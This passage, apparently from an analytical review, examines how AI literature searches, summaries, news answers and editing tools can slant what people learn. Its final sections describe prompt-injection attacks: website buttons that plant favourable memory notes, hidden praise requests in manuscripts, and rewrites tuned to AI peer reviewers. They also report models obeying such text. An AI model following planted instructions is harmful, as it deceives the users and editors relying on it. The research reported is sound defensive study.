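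Subscriptions were only part of the problem. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles before the login. Codex, which the site did not block, found eight. Google Scholar also interrupted both agents. A search for "Spanish plume" returned 11 results in Web of Science, a subscription database that covers only titles, abstracts and keywords, and 183 in Google Scholar, which covers the full text. The publisher Wiley offers many older articles in the journal *Weather* only as scanned images, so a search for the phrase can't match their text. Logging in gave the agents subscriptions and got them past some of the blocks, so the test can't separate the two effects.

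In the first search, the tools were more likely to miss older articles. Together they found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. The login removed this difference for Codex but not for Claude Code, which then found 93% of the articles published since 2020 and 39% of those from before 2000.

Searching for an exact phrase is an unusual test, because 84 of the 102 articles mention the Spanish plume only in passing and a review could safely ignore most of them. But each tool's first search also missed important articles, finding only between four and 12 of the 18 that discuss the subject substantially.

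### How uneven access slants a review

Missing most of the literature does not in itself favour either side. Slant arises when the documents a tool can reach differ in their conclusions from those it can't. Suppose that *F* studies are favourable and *U* are unfavourable, and that the tool can reach a share *a* of the favourable ones and a share *b* of the others. The ratio of favourable to unfavourable studies that it sees is then

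(*F* / *U*) × (*a* / *b*)

If *a* and *b* are equal, the ratio stays the same. Suppose that 40 studies found that car bans helped shops and 60 found that they harmed them, and that the tool can reach 80% of the first group but only 40% of the second. It retrieves 32 favourable studies and 24 unfavourable ones. A model that summarised all 56 perfectly would report that most studies found a benefit, although most of the 100 found harm. This can happen without anyone wanting to mislead the council, and a faithfulness check against the 56 studies would not reveal the error.

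A small set of sources can be slanted by chance, even when a trial's results have no bearing on whether a tool can access it. Of the ten supplement trials discussed earlier, six found no effect, three found a benefit and one found harm. A tool that could reach only four of them, selected at random, would miss the trial that found harm 60% of the time. In about 12% of cases, it would reach more trials that found a benefit than trials that found no effect.

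The studies a tool can access could differ in their conclusions from those it can't, for several reasons. If a treatment looked good in early trials and worse in later ones, a tool that mostly finds recent work would make the evidence look more negative than the full record does, though this may be justified if the later trials were better. If the later trials repeated an early finding without testing it, the tool could miss the article that showed how weak the original evidence was. A company can pay to make favourable studies free to read and put summaries of them on its website, while an independent critique stays behind a paywall.

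News may have a similar problem. During the 2024 US election campaign, VOA, the US international broadcaster, reported that NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, had found that two thirds of the sites it considered high quality blocked generative AI models from using their coverage. *Synthetic Sources?* (Allaham and Diakopoulos, 2026) cites later research in which reputable news sites disallowed AI crawlers (programs that collect web pages) more often than sites carrying misinformation did. Publishers that block crawlers to protect their income can therefore leave AI models with worse sources.

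Users may not learn that a tool failed to reach a source. Columbia Journalism Review's *We Compared Eight AI Search Engines. They're All Bad at Citing News* describes the Tow Center for Digital Journalism's test of how eight AI search tools retrieve and cite news. The tools were generally bad at declining to answer questions they couldn't answer accurately, and gave wrong or speculative answers instead. In a literature review, a failed search can also look like a gap in the research. Al Kalbani and colleagues advise users to check where a tool was blocked before concluding that nobody has studied a question.

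No experiment described here tests whether a blocked website leads to a different conclusion. Lahlou and colleagues varied which papers the model received, but the variation did not come from differences in access. Al Kalbani and colleagues measured access, but then had the tools write from the complete set of 102 articles rather than from the ones each had found. The two effects probably combine, but how often they change a conclusion in practice is unknown.

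### What models do with the documents they have

Even when the source set is complete, the model may not use all of it. In the critical review of food systems, Claude left out 11 of the 31 papers it had been told to cover. One researcher spent eight hours finding the gaps and adding the missing papers, longer than the team thought it would usually take to write a draft from existing notes. Lahlou and colleagues suspect that the papers contained more text than the model could process at once. The 1,500-word limit may also have contributed, since it left fewer than 50 words per paper.

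The review could also distort a paper while quoting its figures correctly. Claude questioned whether sustainable farming could survive in the market, citing a study in which nature conservation provided less than 10% of income for 81% of participating Dutch farms. In the study, these figures were part of a discussion of how essential subsidies had been in keeping farmers' conservation work going. A reader who checked only the numbers would find them accurate but would not learn what point they originally supported.

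Al Kalbani and colleagues tested this stage by giving Codex, Claude Code and Google's NotebookLM all 102 articles on the Spanish plume. They first asked each tool to build a database with one row per article. All three recognised the 18 articles that discuss the plume substantially. But of the 84 articles that only mention it in passing, Claude Code also classed 40% as substantial, NotebookLM 77% and Codex 79%. A review based on these judgements would overstate how much research exists on the plume, and might give a sentence in an introduction the same weight as a study of the plume itself.

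The tools then wrote syntheses on ten set themes. Codex cited 27 of the articles, NotebookLM 41 and Claude Code 79. Of the 18 substantial articles, Codex cited 13, NotebookLM 16 and Claude Code all 18. Leaving out a passing mention is often good judgement, so we can conclude little from the number of citations alone. Claude Code covered all the substantial articles largely because it cited most of the collection.

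Two experts on severe storms, one of whom had led the original review, scored the syntheses from 1 to 5 without knowing which tool had written each one. Average scores for accuracy ranged from 3.6 to 4.3, and both experts scored every tool lower for insight than for accuracy. The expert who had no part in the review gave all three tools between 2.3 and 2.5 for insight and called the texts "just a summary without any insights", while the expert who had led the review gave Claude Code 4.2. The prompt may have limited the tools' insight, because it included lengthy penalties for unsupported statements and no instruction to offer interpretation.

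Some of the faults the experts found would slant a reader's view of the field. Although the prompt prohibited describing anything as a consensus unless the sources demonstrated it, NotebookLM wrote of "absolute consensus", and all three tools overstated how far the articles agreed. One synthesis also described the plume as a warm, moist layer of air, as several of the articles do, but the 1968 article that first explained the mechanism defined it as warm, dry air above a moist layer. A model that follows the most common description will repeat a mistake once enough authors have made it, and only someone who knows the history is likely to object.

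These results come from one set of articles and one attempt by each tool, and two reviewers are too few to rank the tools. But the results do show that better access to articles would not solve the problem by itself, since the tools were given every article and still misjudged which ones mattered.

### Which websites AI answers cite

Most people who use AI search type a question and let the product find sources on the web, rather than supplying a collection of papers. To study those sources, Allaham and Diakopoulos asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity 712 questions about politics, health and the environment. The answers cited 26,266 different pages on 7,675 websites. About 9% of the answers had no citations, which suggests that the model answered from its training, where users can't see the sources.

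The 25 most-cited websites received 23.8% of the citations, and Wikipedia alone received 3.6%. Government sites received a third of the citations within the top 25, but about two fifths of that third went to PubMed Central, a US government archive of medical journal articles, so the official share is smaller than it seems. News outlets hardly appeared in the top 25.

Most of the other websites appeared very rarely, and 59% of all the sites were cited only once. This variety could improve balance by bringing in views that the biggest sites leave out, but it also makes the sources hard to vet. A user may have some idea of how far to trust Wikipedia, but not a health site they have never heard of.

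Many of the cited pages were probably the work of AI themselves. Allaham and Diakopoulos could extract text from 19,154 pages, and detection software classed about 16% of these as AI-generated. The share was 27.8% for Copilot, 14.7% for Gemini, 9.4% for Perplexity and 7.3% for ChatGPT. By topic, it was highest for health, at 16.3% of all cited pages, against 13.3% for the environment and 11.1% for politics. (The paper names the environment as the worst topic, which is true of the number of pages but not of the share.)

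The detector flagged none of 200 human-written texts as AI-generated in a test. It missed about 31% of articles from websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material, so the true share of AI-generated pages may be higher. But the test texts differed from much of what the search tools cited, and the detector cannot always tell whether a model wrote a page or only polished a person's writing.

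Several AI-generated pages may draw on the same few originals, which is a risk for a summary that relies on them. If five websites publish AI-written versions of one press release about car-free streets, a search tool can cite five sources for one claim. Any slant in the first version may also survive into the final answer, even if nobody has planted instructions for the model in the pages. The audit did not check how often either happens. It measured who wrote the pages but did not assess their accuracy or viewpoint, and an AI-generated page isn't necessarily wrong or one-sided.

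There is less evidence on partisan sources. In November 2024, Poynter (2024), a journalism institute, described asking ChatGPT's search feature "Who should I vote for?" The answer drew on recommendations for Florida's ballot measures from *Reason*, a libertarian magazine. A reader who took these for neutral advice would have been getting a libertarian view. This was a single question to an early version of the product, so it shows only that an answer can rely on a partisan source.

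Forum AI's *Introducing NewsBench* describes a far larger test from 2026, in which experts judged 12,542 answers from four popular chatbots. About nine in ten answers on the US midterm elections had at least one material flaw. The flaws were factual mistakes, an evident lean towards one party, and citations of state-controlled foreign media. The combined figure does not show how many answers leaned towards a party, or whether the sources caused the lean. A chatbot could cite balanced sources and still slant the answer through its wording.

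Citations can also make a poor answer look trustworthy. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) reported that, in a NewsGuard audit, chatbots drew on unreliable outlets and sometimes confused long-established publications with Russian propaganda sites that imitated them. According to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026), Forum AI found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were also the most likely to contain buried factual errors. A careful reader can catch some of these errors by opening the links, but can't tell from them what the tool failed to find, could not open or left out.

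## How much slant appears when nobody asks for it?

If an online shop uses a language model to summarize a kettle's customer reviews and the summary is more favorable than the reviews, the shop may have told the model to be positive. But models also change the tone and emphasis of their sources when the prompt asks only for a summary, so a shop that did steer the summary can plausibly blame the model. This default slant is also the baseline for judging an instruction, which matters only to the extent that it moves summaries beyond what a neutral prompt would have produced.

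If a neutral prompt would produce such a favourable digest one time in four, a single favourable digest is weak evidence that the shop asked for slant. Five out of five would occur by chance only about once in 1,000 tries. The shop could still reply that its model writes favourable digests of every product. As with prompt-hacking, rerunning the model with a neutral prompt would test that claim.

### Changes of tone and emphasis

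*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured two kinds of change in six models' summaries of 1,000 long Amazon reviews and 1,000 news interviews. Each summary covered a single review or interview.

For the first score, another model, GPT-4o-mini, labelled each source and summary as positive, negative or neutral. The score is the share of summaries whose label differs from the source's, and it averaged 26.42%. For the second, software split each source into equal thirds and calculated how similar in meaning each third was to the summary, with 1 as the maximum. A summary counted as favouring the start if its similarity to the first third was more than 0.05 higher than to the middle third, which happened in 10.12% of cases.

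An earlier version of the paper, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), reports how the tone changed in summaries by the four older models. For reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral, which affected 21.2% of summaries by Phi-3-mini and 6.2% to 7.4% of those by the other three. For interviews, 8.9% to 13.1% of summaries went from negative to neutral, and 7.3% to 8.6% went from neutral to negative. Complete reversals between positive and negative were rare, occurring in at most 4.0% of review summaries and 0.8% of interview summaries.

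Many of these changes cancel out. Among GPT-3.5's review summaries, 7.9% were more positive than the review and 8.1% were less positive. The 26.42% therefore shows how often the tone changed, not how far the models leaned in one direction, and it would be a poor excuse for a shop whose digests were all too favourable. (The summaries that made people likelier to buy a product, in a separate experiment by Alessa and colleagues, were ones that had become positive.)

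Some of the changes are probably labelling errors. In a test on 500 reviews, GPT-4o-mini's labels matched the customers' star ratings 92% of the time. If it mislabelled 8% of sources and 8% of summaries independently, the two labels would differ about 15% of the time even if no summary changed the tone. Three of the older models scored between 14.5% and 16.0% on the reviews. The effect of labelling errors should be smaller than this estimate, because a confusing review often has a similarly confusing summary, and because some customers give star ratings that don't match what they wrote. Still, the real rate of change is probably below 26%.

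The score for favouring the start could also flag good summaries. Reviewers often open with their verdict, and interviewers usually open by introducing the subject, so a good summary might well resemble the start more than the middle. The score also ignores the final third, and Alessa and colleagues describe its threshold of 0.05 as a simple rule of thumb. To show that position itself matters, researchers would have to move the same passage to different places in the text and see whether the summary changed.

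### Is a change of sentiment always a fault?

During peer review, one reviewer objected that a slight shift in tone can be reasonable editorial judgement. Alessa and colleagues replied that they had chosen material that left little room for such judgement. They argued that a summary of a review should keep the customer's opinion, and that all parts of an interview are equally valid. The area chair agreed that changing the sentiment of a product review is arguably always bad, but disputed the point about interviews, writing that if every part were equally valid, "there would be no point in summarization."

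Even for product reviews, the rule seems too strict. A customer might spend three furious paragraphs on a late delivery and then mention that the kettle works perfectly. Someone choosing a kettle would learn more from a mildly positive summary than an angry one. A summary can also report anger calmly, as in "The customer was annoyed that the kettle arrived late", and a labeller could reasonably call this sentence negative or neutral.

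Researchers disagree about whether a shift toward neutral wording is a fault. Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026), in *When Bigger Isn't Better*, score news summaries higher when more of their sentences are neutral. Alessa and colleagues would count a neutral summary of a positive review as an error. Both choices can be defended, since readers generally want news without the reporter's enthusiasm but want to know whether a customer was enthusiastic. A more useful test of any summary's fairness is whether its readers reach the same view as readers of the source. For example, a summary that changes "I returned it after a week" to "experiences may vary" fails this test.

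The same reviewer pointed out that the study had no human summaries for comparison. Alessa and colleagues answered that people could not write summaries at the scale companies use models, so what matters is whether the models' bias is acceptable. That is a fair point for a company deciding whether to use a model, but without a human baseline we can't tell whether 26% is unusually high.

### Political balance in news summaries

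Huang and colleagues tested 13 open models on FairNews, a collection of 742 articles about 181 news events. Every event had articles from left, centre and right publishers, as rated by AllSides. The basic prompt asked for a comprehensive summary that combined the articles, and software scored each summary on five measures.

| Measure | What a good score means |
|---|---|
| Neutralisation | Most sentences have a neutral tone |
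| Equal fairness | Left, centre and right get similar shares of the summary |
| Ratio fairness | Their shares match their shares of the source articles |
| Entity coverage | The summary keeps many of the people, organisations and places that the articles name |
| Entity sentiment similarity | The summary is about as positive or negative as the articles towards the most frequently named of these |

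No model family did well on all five fairness measures, and sometimes no summary could, because the measures can conflict. If four articles about an event come from the left, one from the centre and one from the right, equal fairness requires a third of the summary to reflect each group, while ratio fairness requires two thirds to reflect the left.

The two standards coincide when the input is balanced, so Huang and colleagues also ran a test with equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles. Each group would make up about 33% of a fair summary. Depending on the model, centrist content made up only 4% to 22%, while right-leaning content ranged from 38% to 66% and left-leaning content from 25% to 54%. Gemma 3 27B leaned furthest right, and the smallest Qwen2.5 model furthest left. Larger models were not consistently fairer, and medium-sized ones often did best within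 their family.

These percentages depend on a classifier that estimates the political leaning of a text. If it rarely recognises centrist writing, it will find too little of it even in a fair summary. The balance of the input is also approximate, because AllSides rates publishers, not individual articles. A left-leaning newspaper can print a plain report of a court ruling, and a faithful summary of that report would not sound left-wing. The differences between models are more convincing than the shortage of centrist content, since the same classifier scored every model on the same articles.

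Huang and colleagues found that the order of the articles made no significant difference to fairness. One of the models they tested, Gemma 3 27B, had favoured the start in 23.7% of review summaries in the study by Alessa and colleagues, more often than any other model there. Gemma may therefore have been responding to what reviewers tend to put first, rather than to position itself. But Huang and colleagues moved whole articles, so their test doesn't rule out a preference for the opening of each one.

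Asking for fairness had mixed results. Huang and colleagues tried four prompts on a medium-sized model from each family. One told the model how to be fair, one gave it the role of a fair summariser, one set out steps for representing several viewpoints, and one listed the publishers' leanings. The step-by-step prompt gave the most consistent improvements, while the list of leanings made performance worse. None of the prompts brought the sentiment towards named people and organisations much closer to that of the sources. In all three families, summaries written with these prompts also kept fewer names. A user who asks for balance may therefore get a calmer summary that leaves out more of the people involved.

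Huang and colleagues also had the largest model in each family pick the fairest of the summaries its family had written. This improved one measure for Llama, changed little for Qwen, and made most measures worse for Gemma.

These results look worse than those from Xia and colleagues' audit of AI browsers, but the tasks are quite different. Staying neutral is easier when working from one neutral article than when combining several that disagree. The studies also used different models and measures.

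### Minority opinions

News outlets come with labels, but in a public consultation someone first has to decide which opinions count as minority views. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* studied 1,000 opinions on tariffs and 1,000 on how AI is changing people's lives. It identified minority views both by using software that picks out unusual opinions and by asking participants whether their view differed from that of most Americans. It then scored, from 0 to 1, how well summaries by 18 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4, represented each opinion.

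On tariffs, people who thought they were in the minority scored up to 0.08 lower than everyone else, and the opinions the software found scored 0.03 lower on average. On AI, the gaps were about 0.02 and 0.04. These gaps are modest, but larger than the differences of 0.001 to 0.002 between randomly chosen groups. For comparison, the best and worst models differed by 0.07 on the study's overall score, which also covers qualities such as neutrality.

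Fewer than 10% of the people in either minority group were in both, and it is debatable how many people from these groups a summary should mention. One person whom the software picked out used AI to help ferment kombucha, which a report on how AI is changing people's lives could leave out without misleading anyone. Another, who claimed a minority view, wrote that more data was needed to judge the tariffs. A summary should mention that doubt if many people share it, but a model can easily omit it and include only the clearer arguments for and against. The scores don't distinguish between these two kinds of omission.

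The scores come from a small model that the researchers trained on human ratings. They had a correlation of only about 0.48 with those ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement, so they are more trustworthy when averaged over many opinions than for any single one.

### Claims broader than the research

A summary can represent every side and still make the evidence sound stronger than it is. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, examined 4,900 summaries of scientific abstracts and articles by ten models. They looked for three kinds of broad conclusion:

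- a claim about a whole category, such as "parental warmth is protective", instead of about the people in the study
- a result in the present tense, which suggests that it holds generally
- a recommendation to act

One abstract reported that the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, but had no effect on their body mass index. LLaMA 3.3 70B wrote that the drug was "an effective and safe treatment option" for improving blood sugar control in such patients. It omitted the placebo, the 26 weeks and the lack of an effect on body mass index.

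Broad conclusions don't always favour a treatment. In another case, a study found that drinking caffeinated coffee did not lead to significantly more of a certain kind of irregular heartbeat. ChatGPT-3.5 wrote that coffee "does not" significantly increase these heartbeats, which turns one study's negative result into a general reassurance. The slant follows the study's conclusion, so a model that summarises mostly favourable trials will tend to exaggerate benefits.

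Of the 100 medical abstracts in the study, 20 already contained a broad conclusion. The table shows how many more of the 100 summaries had one, for the four newer models that received all three prompts.

| Model | Plain request | Told to work step by step | Told to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.3 70B | +69 | +56 | +73 |
| ChatGPT-4o | +45 | +55 | +60 |
| DeepSeek | +26 | +48 | +67 |
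| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +11 | +19 | +4 |

The paper's headline figure of 26% to 73% comes from the first three models. Asking for accuracy made all three worse, and only Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved. Across the models and prompts, asking for accuracy multiplied the odds of a broad conclusion by 1.90. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracies may make them more likely, just as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they have not tested this. A setting that makes the models' output less random cut the odds by 76%, though many chat apps don't let users change it.

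Peters and Chin-Yee did compare AI summaries with human ones, using 100 medical articles that experts had summarized for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a publication for doctors. The AI summaries were more likely to contain a broad conclusion (odds ratio 4.85). As with the tobacco reviews, the percentages differ by less than the odds do. For example, if 40% of the human summaries had a broad conclusion, about 76% of the AI summaries would.

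The comparison probably overstates the gap between models and people in general. It covered GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek but none of the Claude models, which stayed closest to the original abstracts. The human authors were also specialists writing for other specialists. University press offices have more reason to exaggerate and might have exaggerated more.

It is also debatable whether every broad conclusion is a fault. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that generalising is a normal part of science, but they counted any broadening as an error because the user had asked only for a summary. They did not judge whether the evidence justified each claim. In their detailed counts for the four older models, the number of overgeneralised summaries exactly equals the number that switched from past to present tense, under every prompt. Tense therefore seems to have strongly affected the results.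 Writing that a drug "lowers" blood pressure after a large, well-run trial would mislead few readers, but omitting that the trial lasted only 26 weeks could affect a treatment decision.

### Are newer models better?

Neither Peters and Chin-Yee nor Alessa and colleagues found that newer models summarise more faithfully. When simply asked to summarise the medical abstracts, GPT-4 Turbo added 30 broad conclusions and ChatGPT-4o added 45, although ChatGPT-4.5 added only 21. LLaMA 2 added 31 and LLaMA 3.3 added 69. Three successive Claude versions produced one fewer than the abstracts, 11 more and 20 more, though none of these differences was significant. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that training on human ratings may reward confident, widely applicable answers over cautious ones.

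Alessa and colleagues first tested four models and later added two newer ones, Qwen3-4B and Gemma 3 27B:

| Score | Four older models | Two newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Changed sentiment, reviews | 14.5% to 34.5% | 26.5% to 27.8% |
| Changed sentiment, interviews | 21.9% to 26.2% | 41.9% to 45.9% |
| Favoured the start, reviews | 5.4% to 7.6% | 19.6% to 23.7% |
| Favoured the start, interviews | 4.0% to 6.1% | 13.0% to 17.6% |

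Adding two models raised the average rate of changed sentiment from 21.86% to 26.42%, so any such average depends on which models the researchers include. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* describes three of the six models as small, and none of the six was among the strongest even in 2025.

None of the studies described here repeats either test on a model released in 2026, so the old rates could be too high or too low for current products. A company that blames default slant for a favourable digest should have to show that slant in the model it used.

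### Edits that shift the writer's opinion

The best evidence on a recent model comes from editing, which is in one way a stricter test than summarising because an editor doesn't have to leave anything out. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models, including GPT-5.6-Luna, to draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics. LinkedIn offered a similar tool for more than two years before discontinuing it.

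The researchers gave the models human-written arguments or posts and told them to preserve the author's voice and meaning. Software scored the opinion in each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and the researchers subtracted the original score from the edited one. For the improvement task, they used balanced samples of posts for and against each topic, so that the changes would cancel out if a model softened both sides equally. Their main analysis excluded edits that reversed the author's position, since users would probably reject those.

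All nine models shifted opinions in a consistent direction on at least some topics, and models from different companies tended to shift them the same way, such as in favour of gun control and against atheism. In one dataset, Gemma 3 12B made posts more favourable on every topic except atheism. Those topics included both Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump, so a simple partisan lean can't explain the pattern. Perhaps "improving" a post tends to make it more upbeat, though this wouldn't explain the result for atheism.

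A model's stated opinion does not reliably predict how its edits will shift a text. The opinions that models expressed directly correlated only moderately (0.41) with the shifts they introduced. On atheism, the models expressed a favourable view but edited posts to be less favourable.

AI editing can also make different writers sound alike. Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025), in *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, found that AI polishing kept the core content of texts but reduced the variation in their complexity by 21% to 50%. Such polishing could remove the hesitant phrasing that helps readers judge how strongly someone holds a view, although reduced variation is not slant in itself.

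A small shift in each post could add up if people read one another's edited posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues model this by having each person repeatedly average their original opinion, with weight *λ*, and the edited opinions they read, with weight 1 − *λ*. In the simplest version, the AI turns an opinion *x* into *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *ν* is the opinion it leaves unchanged and a smaller *m* means a stronger pull towards it. If everyone starts with the same opinion *x*₀ and the same *λ*, it follows that opinions settle at

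(*λx*₀ + (1 − *λ*)(1 − *m*)*ν*) / (1 − (1 − *λ*)*m*)

Suppose *x*₀ is 0.5, *λ* is 0.2, *m* is 0.9 and *ν* is 0.8. The first edit moves a post from 0.50 to 0.53, but opinions settle at about 0.59, nearly three times as far from the starting point. This example assumes that the AI edits every post and that readers take the edited wording as the author's real opinion. Tsirtsis and colleagues also found amplification in simulations on real social network data, but they did not measure it among users of a live platform.

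Tsirtsis and colleagues examined X's "Explain this post" button by running the Grok model with the instructions that X had published. On posts about abortion, Grok supplied context that supported the post more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. The researchers traced the difference to one guideline in X's instructions. Users who click the button have not asked for either side, and they might wrongly blame the model's training for the slant.

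## Can someone other than the user steer the result?

The guideline that slanted Grok's explanations came from the company that runs the product. Outsiders can also try to steer a model by putting an instruction in a document they expect it to read. Suppose a kettle maker adds a sentence to its product page telling AI systems to recommend the kettle. A shopper would take the sentence for odd advertising, but a model asked to summarise the page might follow it.

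Security researchers call this prompt injection. It is possible because the sources sit in the same prompt as the instructions. Many services just join the two together, according to research summarised in *ChatGPT* (2025), a paper about planted instructions in manuscripts. Developers can mark where the document begins and train the model not to follow instructions inside it. This protection relies only on the model's training, and it sometimes fails.

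### Instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons

Some websites have a "Summarize with AI" button, which opens the visitor's AI assistant with a request already filled in. In February 2026, Microsoft reported that some of these requests also included an instruction to store a favourable note about the company in the assistant's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next.

A visitor could therefore get a fair summary of the page and then, weeks later, slanted advice on which supplier to choose. The assistant also receives the request as if the visitor had typed it, so a model that ignored every instruction in a document could still follow this one.

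Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers examined links to AI assistants in email traffic and found about 50 such prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries, including finance and health. All the companies were real businesses, and one sold security products. Website owners could add the buttons with free software that was marketed as a way to get cited in AI answers.

These were attempts, and Microsoft did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants stored the note or whether any later answer changed. Its examples of harm, such as a finance chief who commits millions to the wrong supplier, are invented. It acknowledged that the prompts worked better on some assistants than others, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier. Microsoft sells an AI assistant and security software, which gives it a reason to present the threat as serious and its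 own assistant as well protected. Users can check for such notes themselves, because most assistants let them view and delete stored memories.

### Requests for praise in manuscripts

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* (2025) reported that 17 preprints (papers posted online before peer review) contained hidden requests for AI tools to review them favourably. The lead authors came from 14 institutions in eight countries, and most of the papers were in computer science. A co-author at KAIST, a South Korean university, called the hidden request inappropriate and said the team would withdraw its paper from ICML, a leading AI conference. According to ICML's *Publication Ethics* page, a preliminary check of 2025 submissions found a handful of cases among accepted papers.

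Seventeen papers is a tiny number, but reporters counted only those they found on one preprint server. The request could affect a review only if a reviewer gave the paper to a model, and neither account indicates whether any reviewer did.

Many reviewers do use models. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (Baumann, Pei and colleagues, 2026) reports that detection software labelled 21% of the 75,800 reviews at another AI conference, ICLR 2026, as AI-generated. If such reviews were spread at random, a paper with four reviews would have a 61% chance of getting at least one of them.

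### How far a planted request moves a review

Two experiments suggest very different levels of danger. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) found that a planted request raised the average rating by about 0.35 points out of 10. *Invisible Text Injection and Peer Review by AI Models* (Choi, Jun and colleagues, 2026), a simulation published in JAMA Network Open, found that it raised the rate of recommended acceptance from 0% to nearly 100%.

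| | Zhu and colleagues | Choi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Manuscripts | 1,441 papers from two AI conferences | One urology paper in four versions, with 30 reviews per condition |
| Models | GPT-5-mini | Claude 3 Haiku, Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o mini |
| Planted text | General request for praise | Praise with a recommendation to accept |
| Result | Average rating rose from 6.86 to 7.21 | Recommended acceptance rose from 0% to nearly 100% |

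Part of the difference comes from what the two studies measured. A recommendation can flip when a score crosses a threshold. Claude 3 Haiku's average score rose by about one point on a five-point scale, from 4.00 to 4.99, but it went from never recommending acceptance to nearly always doing so. The scores also moved much further in the simulation, by 25% to 63% of the scale's range depending on the model, compared with 4% in the larger study.

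GPT-5-mini's scores also had less room to rise because they were already high. Without any planted text, it rated papers 1.16 points higher than human reviewers did and gave 479 of 500 rejected papers a score high enough for acceptance. Keuper (2025), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications*, reported that simple planted instructions produced acceptance rates of up to 100%, but many models accepted more than 95% of papers anyway, so the 100% figure means little on its own. In the simulation by Choi and colleagues, the starting point was zero, so the change was real.

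The result also depends on the planted text and the model. When Zhu and colleagues planted a demand for a perfect score instead of general praise, GPT-5-mini gave a 10 in 30% of cases, which it had never done before. GPT-4o-mini, an older model also in the simulation, gave a 10 in nearly 57%.

Several of the same researchers later compared 12 models on 898 papers in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026). They found that the effect of one planted request varied sharply between model families. In a substantial share of cases, the request raised a low-scoring paper to a rating that would normally mean acceptance.

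The gap between GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o-mini suggests that newer models are harder to steer, so the JAMA Network Open result probably overstates the risk from the best current models. *Prompting Science Report 5* (Wanjura, Shapiro and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern when models graded work. It also found that models that resisted a planted instruction almost never mentioned it, so a reviewer would not learn that the author had tried to influence the result.

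Reviewers may not use the best models, however. *Susceptibility of large language models to hidden nudge injection* (Tomazini, Bianchini and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were free or cheap in 2025 on 180 medical manuscripts. After each model made its recommendation, the researchers planted an instruction in the manuscript to make the opposite recommendation. This changed 84.4% of recommendations overall, ranging from 57.2% for Claude Opus 4 to 100% for DeepSeek-V3. Telling the models to disregard any recommendation inside the manuscript reduced the overall figure only to 76.8%, and the paper concludes that warnings do little.

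This seems too pessimistic about requests for acceptance, which are the ones authors have a reason to plant. The models had initially recommended acceptance in 643 of 720 cases, so most of the planted instructions were to reject. In the other 77 cases, the instruction was to accept, and the models complied 58 times (75%) without the warning and 31 times (40%) with it. Those numbers are small, and the researchers did not rerun the unaltered manuscripts to see how often a recommendation changes by itself. Models also sometimes flagged the planted text and still followed it. After the warning, DeepSeek-V3 pointed out the text in 61.1% of manuscripts but changed 99.4% of its recommendations.

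None of these experiments involved a real editorial decision. Conferences usually collect several reviews of each paper, and raising one of four scores by 0.35 raises the average by less than 0.1.

### Rewriting a paper to please the model

An author can also raise an AI reviewer's score without planting anything. For each of 60 papers submitted to ICLR 2026, Baumann and colleagues gave a model the paper and an AI-written review of it, then prompted it once to rewrite the paper. Each rewrite cost about $0.25 and involved no new experiments or human checking. This "paper laundering", as they call it, raised scores by an average of 0.45 points on a ten-point scale across 24 combinations of prompt, rewriting model and reviewing model.

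This is slightly more than the 0.35 points from a planted request, although the papers and models differ. The method also didn't violate conference policies at the time, which let authors use AI to improve their writing. A ban on planted instructions therefore leaves authors with a permitted method that may work about as well.

Whether laundering is cheating depends partly on whether it made the papers better. Baumann and colleagues argue that it didn't, because the rewriting mostly added hedges such as "may" and emphatic words such as "robust", and the more substantive edits were mostly interpretations that the results did not support. They base this on the changes in the text, but asking human reviewers to score both versions would have been a stronger test. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records,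 cautions that a higher score for the same science could reflect clearer writing as well as manipulation.

### Why similar reviewers are easier to steer

One rewrite can get favorable reviews from several AI reviewers because the reviewers resemble one another. Baumann and colleagues measured how similar reviews were in content and language, with 1 as the maximum. Two human reviews of the same paper averaged 0.81, and two AI reviews averaged 0.88. Reviews of different papers should have less in common, but there the gap was wider, with scores of 0.47 for human reviewers, 0.55 for Claude and 0.65 for GPT-5.1. One stock question appeared in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for fewer than 1%.

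All these AI reviews came from the same prompt, which would itself make them alike. The gap was much smaller among real reviews at ICLR 2026, where reviewers presumably used many different prompts. Reviews of different papers there had an average similarity of 0.486 if they were labelled as fully AI-generated and 0.467 otherwise.

AI reviewers can also overlook the same kinds of problems. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, unclear presentation made up 24% of the weaknesses that human reviewers raised but only 5% of those in GPT-5-mini's reviews. A committee relying on such reviews would hear much less about unclear presentation, even if every criticism it received was correct.

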